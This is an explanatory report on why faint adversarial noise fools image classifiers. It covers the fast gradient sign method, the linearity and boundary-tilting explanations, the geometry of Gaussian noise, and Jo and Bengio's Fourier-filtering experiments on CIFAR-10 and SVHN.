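# Why small noise misleads neural networks, and whether they learn concepts or surface regularities

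## Background: noise, surface regularities and concepts

Adversarial examples are inputs that closely resemble ordinary ones but cause a machine-learning system to give a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, someone adds faint noise to a photograph. A person still sees the same object, but an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now gives it an unrelated label. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), traces adversarial examples to 2004 work on the simple classifiers in spam filters, and those that fool deep neural networks to 2013.

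Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, wrote that no explanation of adversarial examples was widely accepted, and Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, still calls their origin an open area of research. One explanation, proposed by Jo and Bengio (2017) in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, is that networks tend to learn surface regularities of their training data instead of concepts. A surface regularity is a statistical pattern that predicts the label in the training data but can change while the object or meaning stays the same. For example, grass in the background predicts the label "cow" in many collections of photographs, but a cow can also stand on a beach. A concept is what stays the same across every change that doesn't alter the right answer for a person.

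### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, with one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour image. Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, uses the example of a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which is a list of 3,072 numbers. The classifier turns this list into ten scores, one for each class. The simplest way to compute a score is to multiply every input number by a weight and add up the products, using a separate set of weights for each class.

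A neural network repeats this step in layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below and passes it through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The last layer outputs a score for each class, called a logit. The class with the highest logit is the network's answer, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

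Training sets the network's weights. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes a cycle in which the system makes predictions for a batch of examples from the training set and compares each prediction with its label. The loss measures the difference. Classifiers commonly use the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 means a loss of about 2.3. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. Training moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite the gradient and repeats this over many batches. Engineers keep other examples back as a test set, and accuracy on the test set estimates how well the network will do on new inputs of the same kind.

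Training reinforces any pattern that lowers the loss on the training images, whether or not a person would recognise it. The gradient calculation used in training can also be applied to the pixels while the weights stay fixed. It then gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss, and many attacks use this to find their noise.

Most experiments on this question study two kinds of network. A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image, so an edge produces the same response wherever it lies. Later layers combine these local responses into larger patterns. A transformer cuts its input into pieces, such as fragments of text or square patches of an image. Each layer computes how much every piece should use information from every other, so distant parts of the input can affect one another directly.

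Four image collections recur in this report. MNIST contains handwritten digits, with 60,000 greyscale training images of 784 pixels each. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits from photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Both use colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The most widely used version of ImageNet contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

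### The size and kind of a change

Whether a change to an image counts as small depends on how one measures it. Take an image of four grey pixels with the values 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. A perturbation is a change that someone adds to an input, here a list of four numbers such as (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). Its L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

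√(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.2

The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the size of its largest single change, so a perturbation that changes each of four pixels by 0.1 has an L-infinity norm of 0.1. The perturbation (0.2, 0, 0, 0) has the same L2 norm but twice the L-infinity norm, because it changes one pixel by 0.2. Experimenters usually set an upper limit, the budget ε (epsilon), and allow every perturbation whose norm does not exceed it.

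A change of 0.1 in every pixel has an L-infinity norm of 0.1 in an image of any size, but its L2 norm grows with the square root of the number of pixels and is 2.8 for an MNIST digit. Neither norm closely matches human vision. Moving a sharply detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large value on both, though hardly anyone would notice the change.

Random noise is a perturbation drawn without regard to the network, for example an independent value from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution added to every pixel. An adversarial perturbation is a change of limited size, computed to make a particular network err. Random noise therefore tests the network on typical images close to the original, while an adversary searches for the worst one within the size limit. A network can classify nearly all of these nearby images correctly and still fail on one of them. Distribution shift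 is a systematic difference between training data and test data. It involves no adversary and occurs, for example, when a network trained on daytime photographs has to label photographs taken at night.

Adversarial training is the most direct countermeasure. At each step of training, an attack perturbs the inputs to raise the network's error, and the network then learns from the perturbed inputs with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the aim in one formula:

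minimise over θ: E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input with the label y, L for the loss, S for the set of allowed perturbations, and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum by changing the image in repeated small steps that raised the loss, moving it back into the allowed set after each step. If the loss is small for every perturbation in S, no attack within S can succeed. This guarantee does not cover changes outside S, so training against small L-infinity changes guarantees nothing about rotated or recoloured images. NIST notes that adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data.

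### The finding of 2013

The present discussion began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). Given an image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation r, measured by L2 norm, that made the network assign x + r to l. Biggio and colleagues independently developed a similar gradient-based method the same year. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) later summarized the ImageNet results, stating that people could not tell the altered photographs from the originals by eye.

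On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the L2 norm divided by 28, the square root of 784. Adversarial perturbations with a distortion of 0.063 reduced accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise about sixteen times as large, with a standard deviation of 1 (the full range from black to white), left accuracy at 51%, where guessing would give about 10%. The zero is expected, since the search for a perturbation continues until the network errs, but the small size of the perturbations needs explaining. The comparison shows that the effect of noise depends on its structure as well as its size.

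The perturbations also transferred between networks. An image computed to fool one network often fooled others that had a different architecture or were trained on a different subset of the data, though far less reliably than it fooled its original target. Because the same changes fooled several networks, the cause must have been something the networks had in common, in their data or their way of computing, rather than an accident of one training run.

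Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial inputs might be so improbable that they hardly ever turn up in a test set, yet lie near almost every test image, much as there is a rational number near every point on a line. They also calculated how strongly each layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. In slides for a reading group, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), the statistician Cosma Shalizi objected that this calculation gives only an upper bound, and that the bound describes the network as a whole rather than its behaviour near a given image.

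Researchers had often interpreted a single unit in a network by collecting the images that activated it most and naming what those images had in common. In their 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues also tried this with random directions, which are random weighted mixtures of the units in a layer, and found that the highest-scoring images looked just as coherent. They suggested that meaning lies in the space of activations and not in single units. On this view, researchers should look for feature directions. A feature is any measurable pattern in the input that helps to predict the label, and a feature direction is a direction in the activations that stands for one feature.

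The evidence for the stronger half of that claim is weak. People find themes in almost anything, as Shalizi pointed out with an experiment in which volunteers found a common topic, such as motel service, in random lists of words. Images along a random direction may therefore look coherent more because of the viewer than because of the network. In later measurements, single units had a larger role. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites earlier work in which the directions of single units matched meaningful concepts more closely than random directions did. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports units that respond to trees in networks trained without tree labels. A concept can still be spread over many units, but single units are not equivalent to random mixtures of units.

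### Telling a regularity from a concept

We can't tell from accuracy on an ordinary test set whether a network has learned the concept, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and share their regularities. Shalizi recalls an apocryphal story about a network that was supposed to distinguish tanks from trucks in aerial photographs but had learned about parking lots instead. If the trucks in the collection were in parking lots and the tanks were in fields, a parking lot detector would score as well as a truck detector on more photographs from that collection.

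To test whether a network relies on a concept or a surface regularity, one can change one of them, hold the other fixed, and see which the network follows. For example, a photograph can show a tank in a parking lot, outside its usual surroundings. If the network answers "truck", it has followed the surface regularity. One can also replace only the ground beneath the tank and count how often the answer changes.

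For a fair test, Jo and Bengio require that the alteration leave the object recognisable to people and change the statistics of the images in a definite way. They also require that the network's accuracy differ noticeably between original and altered images. This is better read as the outcome, because a test that had to produce a gap could never count against the hypothesis. A gap may also arise because the alteration removed information that any classifier would need. Training a second network on the altered images is a way to check, since the information must still be there if that network classifies them well. Jo and Bengio also concede that comparing a network directly with a person is unfair, because the person has seen objects in every sort of light and from every side, while the network has been trained on a single collection of images.

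Passing a test is also limited evidence that a network has learned a concept. A network that ignores the ground beneath a tank may still depend on the colour of the tank's paint. A network that has learned the concept should answer correctly under every change that doesn't affect the right answer, but an experiment can only rule out reliance on the regularities it varied.

### Where fragility could arise

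Even a clear result from this test would not show why tiny perturbations mislead networks. The fragility could come from the geometry of the input space, the cues a network has learned, or the way it stores them.

The geometry of high-dimensional spaces would affect any classifier with enough input dimensions, whatever it had learned. In many dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface: the outermost 1% of the radius holds about 4% of the volume in four dimensions, and more than 99.9% in 784. A member of Shalizi's audience inferred that most inputs should lie near some boundary between classes unless the margin, the distance from an input to the point where the answer changes, is very large. This argument is suggestive at best, since real images do not fill the space evenly. Shalizi added that even ten million training images leave wide gaps around every one of them, and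 ordinary training does not penalise erratic answers inside the gaps. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy stress that linear classifiers with no hidden layers are vulnerable as well, which supports the geometric explanation and shows that depth is not necessary for the vulnerability.

If the learned cues cause the errors, then the errors should depend heavily on the training data. Two networks of the same design would fail in different ways if their training data had different regularities, and a perturbation would work by changing a pattern that the network uses and a person ignores. This would also explain transfer, where a perturbation made for one network fools another, because networks trained on similar data can rely on the same patterns.

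The way a network stores its features may make it fragile even when every cue it uses is a good one. A network may store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions of these features would then overlap, so many small changes could add up to a false reading. If so, changing how a network stores its features should change how fragile it is, even with the same data. Experiments cannot always separate the effects of storage from those of the cues. Elimadi argues that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile cues, which leaves it fewer features to store, so this one intervention would change both.

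## The panda image: directed noise and random noise

The most familiar adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern of noise, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two images look the same to a person. The noise changed each colour value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

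They computed this noise with the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here η is the perturbation, and ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The method keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient, multiplies it by ε and adds the result to the image. The four grey pixels from the background section were (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4). If their gradient is (0.3, −0.02, −1.1, 0.004) and ε = 0.1, the new pixels are (0.3, 0.7, 0.4, 0.5).

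The second pixel moves as far as the third, even though the loss is 55 times as sensitive to the third. This is the best choice under an L-infinity limit, because the limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing one pixel less does not allow a larger change to another. The method assumes that the loss changes linearly near the image. It therefore finds the most damaging perturbation within the limit for a linear classifier with two classes, but only an approximation for a deep network. However, it needs only one gradient calculation, whereas the 2013 attack required a search.

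One such step fooled most networks on most images. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network (whose units output the largest of several weighted sums) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional version misclassified 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1. The MNIST noise is easy to see, since 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read the digits. For ImageNet, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of about 63–69% for ε between 2 and 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The error rate varied by only about six points over this sixteenfold range, possibly because the straight-line approximation gets worse as the step gets longer.

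### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained the method's success by arguing that neural networks behave too much like linear classifiers. Consider a linear classifier with d inputs, whose weights all have size m but differ in sign. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, each product of input and weight grows by εm, so the score changes by

ε · m · d

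Now suppose the signs of the changes are random. Each product then rises or falls by εm with equal probability, and most of the changes cancel. The average total is zero. The variances add up to d · ε²m², so the typical size of the total, its standard deviation, is

ε · m · √d

Directed noise therefore moves the score √d times as far as random noise of the same size per input. The ratio is 2 with four inputs and about 388 with the 150,528 inputs of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. For that image, random noise would have to change each colour value about 388 times as much to have the same typical effect. This is impossible if the directed noise uses the smallest step in an 8-bit image, because there are only 255 steps between black and white.

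The same cancellation makes random noise a poor training aid, since noise that leaves the score unchanged on average rarely produces a difficult training image. As a control for adversarial training, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained maxout networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial changes. The error rate under attack was 86.2% when they added or subtracted ε at random in each pixel, and 90.4% when they drew each change uniformly from the range between −ε and ε. With adversarial training, it was 17.9%.

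*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear explanation empirically. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at bends, and the paper reports that an image and its adversarial version usually lie on different pieces. It also found significantly more non-linearity along the fast gradient sign direction than along random ones. This rules out the strict version of the explanation, in which the network is exactly linear between the two images. It is weaker evidence against the looser version, because a function can bend many times and still rise about as far as a straight line would.

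### From errors in noise to the nearest error

The nearest error to an image can be far closer than the noise that reveals it. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, derived a formula that links the two. Suppose the boundary between the right and wrong answers is flat near an image, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel. Movement parallel to the boundary never crosses it, so only the part of the noise that points straight at it matters. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If the boundary lies at distance D, the noise crosses it with probability μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

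D = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

If σ = 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, the nearest error lies at an L2 distance of about 0.23, because the inverse normal of 0.01 is about −2.33. A typical noise vector has length σ√d, which is about 39 for a 224 by 224 colour image, so the nearest error is about 170 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is. Spread evenly over all the colour values, a distance of 0.23 is a change of 0.0006 per value, about a sixth of the smallest step in an 8-bit file. In three dimensions, the typical noise vector would be only 0.17 long, and the nearest error would be further from the original than most noisy copies.

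Ford and colleagues checked this against networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they estimated the noise level at which the network made errors 1% of the time, and they searched for the nearest error with repeated gradient steps. Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors further away than predicted. On this evidence, an ordinary failure rate in noise and a roughly flat boundary are enough to explain why adversarial perturbations are small, without assuming a strangely shaped boundary.

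One of their ImageNet examples is another panda. With σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula estimates that the boundary with that class is 0.246 away, and an attack aimed at the same label found an error at 0.189. An attack allowed any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. An estimate based on one wrong class can therefore miss a much closer boundary with another.

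A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for a boundary of any shape, but it applies to the noisy copies, not the clean image. If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary gives the greatest median distance to an error the theorem allows. The five networks in the study were already close to this limit, so a greater distance requires fewer errors in noise. For a median distance of 0.5 at σ = 0.1, the error rate in noise could be no higher than about 3 in 10 million.

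### Why random testing misses the weakness

An error rate of 1% would show up after a few hundred noisy copies. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, studied classifiers that appear to have a much lower error rate than that under random noise but are still easy to attack. They split three image collections into pairs of classes and trained a separate convolutional network on each pair. They also tested two pretrained ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and VGG19. For each image, they looked for a small successful attack along the gradient, then tried 2,000 random perturbations with L2 norms up to two, five or ten times that of the attack.

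The noise columns below show the share of attackable test images for which at least one random perturbation changed the answer. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. For the three collections split into pairs, the values are medians over several of the pairs.

| Test data | Input values | Images open to attack | Noise 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
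| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

To explain the gap, Sutton and colleagues begin with a single image at distance D from a flat boundary. If one draws a perturbation evenly from a ball of radius R around the image, the chance that it crosses the boundary is at most

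½ · (1 − D²/R²)^(d/2)

The chance falls exponentially as the image gets larger, because the number of inputs is in the exponent. For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball with ten times the radius of the attack, the chance is at most about one in ten million per trial. Someone testing such a classifier with random noise would need millions of trials per image to expect one failure.

The networks in the table failed far more often than this. At one in ten million per trial, 2,000 trials should find errors on about 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 images, but the experiment found them on 40.57%. One possible reason is that the attack searched along a single gradient direction and may have missed closer errors. If the true distance were half the measured one, the limit would rise to about 1% per trial, which over 2,000 trials would be more than enough to account for the result. Curved boundaries could also contribute.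 The flat model predicts the direction of the effect correctly, but not its size in these networks.

The second part of the framework explains how a classifier can be both accurate and fragile. Two classes of data fill two balls of radius 1, whose centres are a short distance 2D apart, and a flat boundary runs halfway between them. The balls overlap heavily, but in many dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre, so nearly every point is on the correct side of the boundary, at a distance of about D. A push slightly longer than D towards the boundary therefore changes almost any answer, and the gradient gives exactly this direction. Random pushes almost never change the answer, even when they are much longer. With D = 0.05, 150,528 dimensions and evenly distributed data, a random vector of length up to 2.5 changes the answer with a probability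 of at most about 2 in 10 million.

In this model, random noise doesn't reveal the weakness because of the margin. In d dimensions, a random vector of length R has a component of only about R/√d towards the boundary. As d grows, this component shrinks and soon falls far short of a fixed margin D. Sutton and colleagues also analysed two half-balls that meet along their flat faces with no gap. There the typical distance to the boundary shrinks at the same rate as the component, so random noise changes a steady share of the answers in any number of dimensions. Ford and colleagues describe the same geometry but hold the noise per pixel constant, so the length of the whole noise vector grows with √d.

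In CIFAR-10 experiments, Sutton and colleagues found that training with even large random noise lowered accuracy considerably without significantly reducing the share of images open to attack. Ford and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise increased the average distance to the nearest error, though less than adversarial training did. These results are compatible, because an attack can still succeed on an image after its nearest error has moved a little further away.

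### Whether high dimension is enough

The square-root argument compares directed noise with random noise, but it does not establish that a small amount of directed noise is enough to fool a classifier. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out that the linear explanation considers how much the score changes but ignores the score's original size. If the image grows while the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the change and the original score both grow in proportion to d, so their ratio stays constant.

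In the linear classifier with weights of size m, a directed change of ε = S/(md) per pixel lowers a score S to zero. If S grows in proportion to the number of pixels d, the required ε is the same for large and small images. If most of the products in the score cancel, so that S grows only with √d, the required ε shrinks as the image gets larger. High dimension therefore makes the classifier easier to fool when each pixel contributes only a little net evidence for the right answer.

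To test their objection, Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers to separate handwritten 3s from 7s, one on the usual 28 by 28 pixel images and one on digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make 99% of the test digits fail, they needed perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both work out to about 0.16 per pixel, so the enlarged digits were no easier to attack despite having more than 50 times as many pixels. The advantage of directed over random noise would still rise from 28 to 200, because enlarging the digits makes independent random noise weaker relative to the score.

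They also constructed two classes for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. In both, the left half of a 100 by 100 image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. An attack on it has to turn the black half white, and by then a person would also put the image in the other class.

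Their alternative explanation is boundary tilting. They compare trained classifiers with the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the training images of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the closer average. Its boundary lies at right angles to the line between the two averages. A trained classifier can tilt away from this position by giving weight to a pattern of pixels that hardly varies in the data. The tilt has almost no effect on ordinary images, because they all have nearly the same value for that pattern, but an attacker can change the pattern at will. In one calculation, the data vary a million times less along such a pattern than along the useful direction. Tilting the classifier from 9 to 81 degrees then changes only 0.2% of its answers but moves the boundary about six times closer to the images.

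Tanay and Griffin produced this effect in the black-and-white example by replacing 5% of the images with pure noise. With regularisation, which here limits how closely the classifier fits individual training images, the classifier tilted about 3 degrees from the nearest-centroid direction. Without it, the classifier fitted every noise image and tilted about 87 degrees. Tiny, fine-grained perturbations, much like the one on the panda, then fooled it. The images had the same number of pixels in both cases, so dimension alone cannot explain the difference.

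It is less certain that tilting also explains the panda. Tanay and Griffin proposed that deep networks suffer from a non-linear form of it, caused by overfitting, but they had no regularisation method that could test this. Even for linear classifiers, their remedy stopped working when they rescaled the inputs so that patterns that vary little counted as much as the others. Such patterns can also carry real information about the label, so a classifier that uses them isn't necessarily overfitting. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. This would fit the observation that perturbations against adversarially trained networks keep images closer to the real data.

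### Training on images that are mostly noise

The nearest-centroid rule also appears in networks trained on almost unrecognisable images. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) gave each pixel of the training images a probability p of being replaced by a random grey value, and left the labels correct. They trained small networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), then tested the networks on clean images.

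At p = 0.75, a person can hardly make out the training images, but the networks still correctly classified about 80–90% of clean MNIST digits and 70–80% of the images in the other two collections. Accuracy didn't fall to 10%, the rate expected from guessing, until p approached 1.

The cancellation that weakens random noise in an attack also makes this learning possible. In any one training image the noise drowns the signal. Over thousands of images, the random values average out, while the surviving pixels of each class add up to a faint version of its average image. Tahmassebpur and colleagues derived the resulting rule for very wide networks near p = 1. The network chooses the class i with the highest value of

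(1/d) · Σₖ xₖ · (average of pixel k in class i − average of pixel k in all classes)

Here xₖ is pixel k of the test image. The rule is the same for any number of layers and for a wide class of activation functions and noise distributions. The derivation also predicts how the signal-to-noise ratio of a score (its squared mean divided by its variance) depends on the data:

signal-to-noise ratio ∝ (1 − p)² · d · N/C

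N is the number of training images and C is the number of classes. Doubling either the number of pixels or the number of images per class should double the ratio, so high dimension helps the network here. On MNIST with p = 0.97, the measured ratio rose with N and d almost exactly as predicted. The outputs of networks with 2,048 units per layer also matched the rule closely, but their accuracy began to deviate from it when p fell below about 0.9. The rule therefore describes learning under extreme corruption, not the ordinary training that produced GoogLeNet.

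In this case, one blurred template per class was enough for good accuracy on clean images, without anything like the concept of a digit. This worked only because the digits in MNIST are centred and similar in size. Tahmassebpur and colleagues note that the accuracy depends on how well the class averages separate the data, so the method may not work on every dataset.

When the test images were noisy, networks were most accurate if they had trained on images with about the same level of corruption. Tanay and Griffin's geometric account implies that a network pushed towards the nearest-centroid rule should have little tilt for an attacker to exploit. Tahmassebpur and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they measured accuracy only on clean and randomly corrupted images.

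## Filtered photographs: image statistics or objects

Random noise disturbs every pattern in an image, so an error under noise doesn't show which pattern the network was using. Jo and Bengio instead used the Fourier transform to choose patterns, removed them from whole image collections, and measured how well networks classified the filtered images.

### Images as sums of waves

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped patterns whose brightness rises and falls in waves. Each pattern has a direction and a frequency, which is the number of waves that fit across the image. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, while high frequencies carry fine detail such as fur, grain and the sharpness of edges.

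A single row of pixels shows how this works. The four grey pixels used earlier, (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4), are the sum of three parts:

(0.475, 0.475, 0.475, 0.475) + (−0.15, 0.2, 0.15, −0.2) + (−0.125, 0.125, −0.125, 0.125)

The first part is the average brightness. The second completes one wave over the four pixels, and the third alternates from pixel to pixel, which is the highest frequency possible with four pixels. Without the third part, the row becomes (0.325, 0.675, 0.625, 0.275), and its largest jump between neighbours falls from 0.6 to 0.35. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies like this, which blurs the image.

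For an image of width W and height H, the formula is

F(k, l) = (1/√(WH)) · Σ X(w, h) · e^(−2πi(kw/W + lh/H))

Here X(w, h) is the value of the pixel in column w and row h, and the sum runs over all pixels. The numbers k and l give the frequency across and down the image. Each F(k, l) is a complex number whose size gives the strength of the pattern at that frequency and whose angle gives its position. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 such numbers per colour, and the inverse transform turns them back into the original image.

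The energy of a pattern is the square of its strength. Jo and Bengio note that in natural images, the energy at frequency f is roughly proportional to 1/f^(2−η), where η is small and depends on the type of image. If η is zero, a pattern with ten times the frequency has a hundredth of the energy. Energy falls with frequency because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface, so brightness changes slowly over most of a photograph. An image can therefore lose many of its high frequencies and still keep most of its energy.

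### Training on one version, testing on another

Jo and Bengio hypothesised that surface regularities shared by training and test photographs are enough for a high test score, and that adversarial perturbations work by destroying those regularities. They altered the images by filtering them rather than using photographic negatives, because people also find negatives hard to recognise. They left out MNIST because filtering made its digits hard to read.

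They made two altered versions of each dataset, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A radial mask removed every frequency beyond a fixed distance from zero. The radius was 11 for CIFAR-10, which keeps 377 of the 1,024 frequencies, and 4.25 for SVHN, which keeps 61. A random mask removed each frequency, including low ones, with 10% probability. They drew this mask once and applied it to every image, with different frequencies removed for each colour.

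They then trained residual networks of two designs, one with 92 layers and one with 200. A residual network is a convolutional network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, which keeps very deep networks trainable. They trained each network on one version of the images or on all three together, and tested it on every version. The table gives the error rates of the 200-layer network on CIFAR-10. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates in a row, in percentage points.

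| Training images | Unfiltered test images | Radially filtered | Randomly filtered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% | 18.15 |
| Radially filtered | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% | 10.74 |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.9% | 28.29 |
| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.3% | 1.88 |

Information destroyed by the filter explains about 2 points of the 18-point rise in error from 5.22% to 23.37%, because the network trained on radially filtered images misclassified only 7.07% of them. The other 16 points depend on what the network trained on unfiltered images had learned to use.

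The same calculation gives a weaker result for SVHN. The 200-layer network trained on unfiltered house numbers misclassified 1.88% of unfiltered images and 8.31% of radially filtered ones, while the network trained on radially filtered images misclassified 4.90% of them. Nearly half of the 6.43-point gap may therefore come from lost information, which is plausible because the filter removes 94% of the frequencies.

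Depth made little difference. On CIFAR-10, the 92-layer network had a gap of 20.21 points after training on unfiltered images and 28.27 after training on randomly filtered ones. More than doubling the number of layers reduced the first gap by two points and did not reduce the second.

### How much the gap establishes

Jo and Bengio concluded that the networks relied on the Fourier statistics of their training images. But the failures were mostly in one direction. Networks trained on either kind of filtered image had error rates of about 6.4% on unfiltered images, close to the 5.22% of the network trained on unfiltered images. The network trained on radially filtered images did better on unfiltered images than on radially filtered ones. If networks depended on matching the overall statistics of their training set, those trained on filtered images should have made more errors on unfiltered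 ones. The table better fits a narrower explanation, that networks fail when frequencies they use are missing, while unfamiliar extra frequencies do little harm.

Jo and Bengio also took the low error rates on unfiltered images as a sign that filtering had left the pictures perceptually close to the originals. Their only direct evidence of this was a set of example images, and they did not measure how accurately people classified the filtered ones. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so people may also make more mistakes when the fine detail is gone. The networks' 16-point excess error distinguishes them from people only if human error rises by much less.

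The experiments also used a single random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other random choices. Networks of two depths showed nearly the same large gaps, so these gaps are unlikely to be an accident of one training run, though differences of a point or so could be. A different random mask might have changed the results more than a new seed would, because it could have removed more important or less important frequencies.

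Training on all three versions nearly removed the gap. On each version, the network trained on all three came within half a point of the network trained on that version alone. Jo and Bengio thought it more likely that the network had acquired a superficial tolerance of the three kinds of statistics than that it had learned the concepts. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require testing the network on a change absent from its training, but every test image came from a version it had trained on.

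### What noise training helps and harms

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) ran tests of this kind in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, using CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images, each at five strengths. The table shows some of their accuracy results, averaged over the five strengths. Shot noise resembles the grain of a photograph taken in dim light, and glass blur imitates a view through frosted glass. The network in the last column received its images through a low-pass filter.

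| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise training | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 87.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| Lower contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% |

Noise and blur mainly change the high frequencies of a photograph, while fog and lower contrast mainly change the low ones. Yin and colleagues therefore proposed that noise training and adversarial training teach a network to ignore high frequencies and depend more on low ones. The network with the low-pass filter, which removed the high frequencies, showed the same pattern of gains and losses.

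They also added waves of equal L2 norm to the test images, one wave at a time. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to waves of all but the lowest frequencies. The other two training methods made networks much more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest.

Training on low-frequency noise did not help a network with fog, as it should have if only frequency mattered. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, although it became more robust to single low-frequency waves. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry so much of the image.

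The fog result supports Jo and Bengio's doubt about augmentation. The objects were still identifiable in heavy fog, since the ordinary network scored 74.3%. A network that had learned the concept of a ship should not become 28 points worse in fog after training on noise with the same frequencies.

More varied training did improve accuracy on new corruptions. When Yin and colleagues trained on every available corruption except the one used for testing, accuracy on impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, rose from 54.3% to 90.2%. Accuracy at lower contrast rose from 82.3% to 90.2%. The smaller gain on contrast is better evidence that learning extends beyond the trained corruptions, because the training set still contained other kinds of noise when impulse noise was left out, but nothing as similar to a change in contrast.

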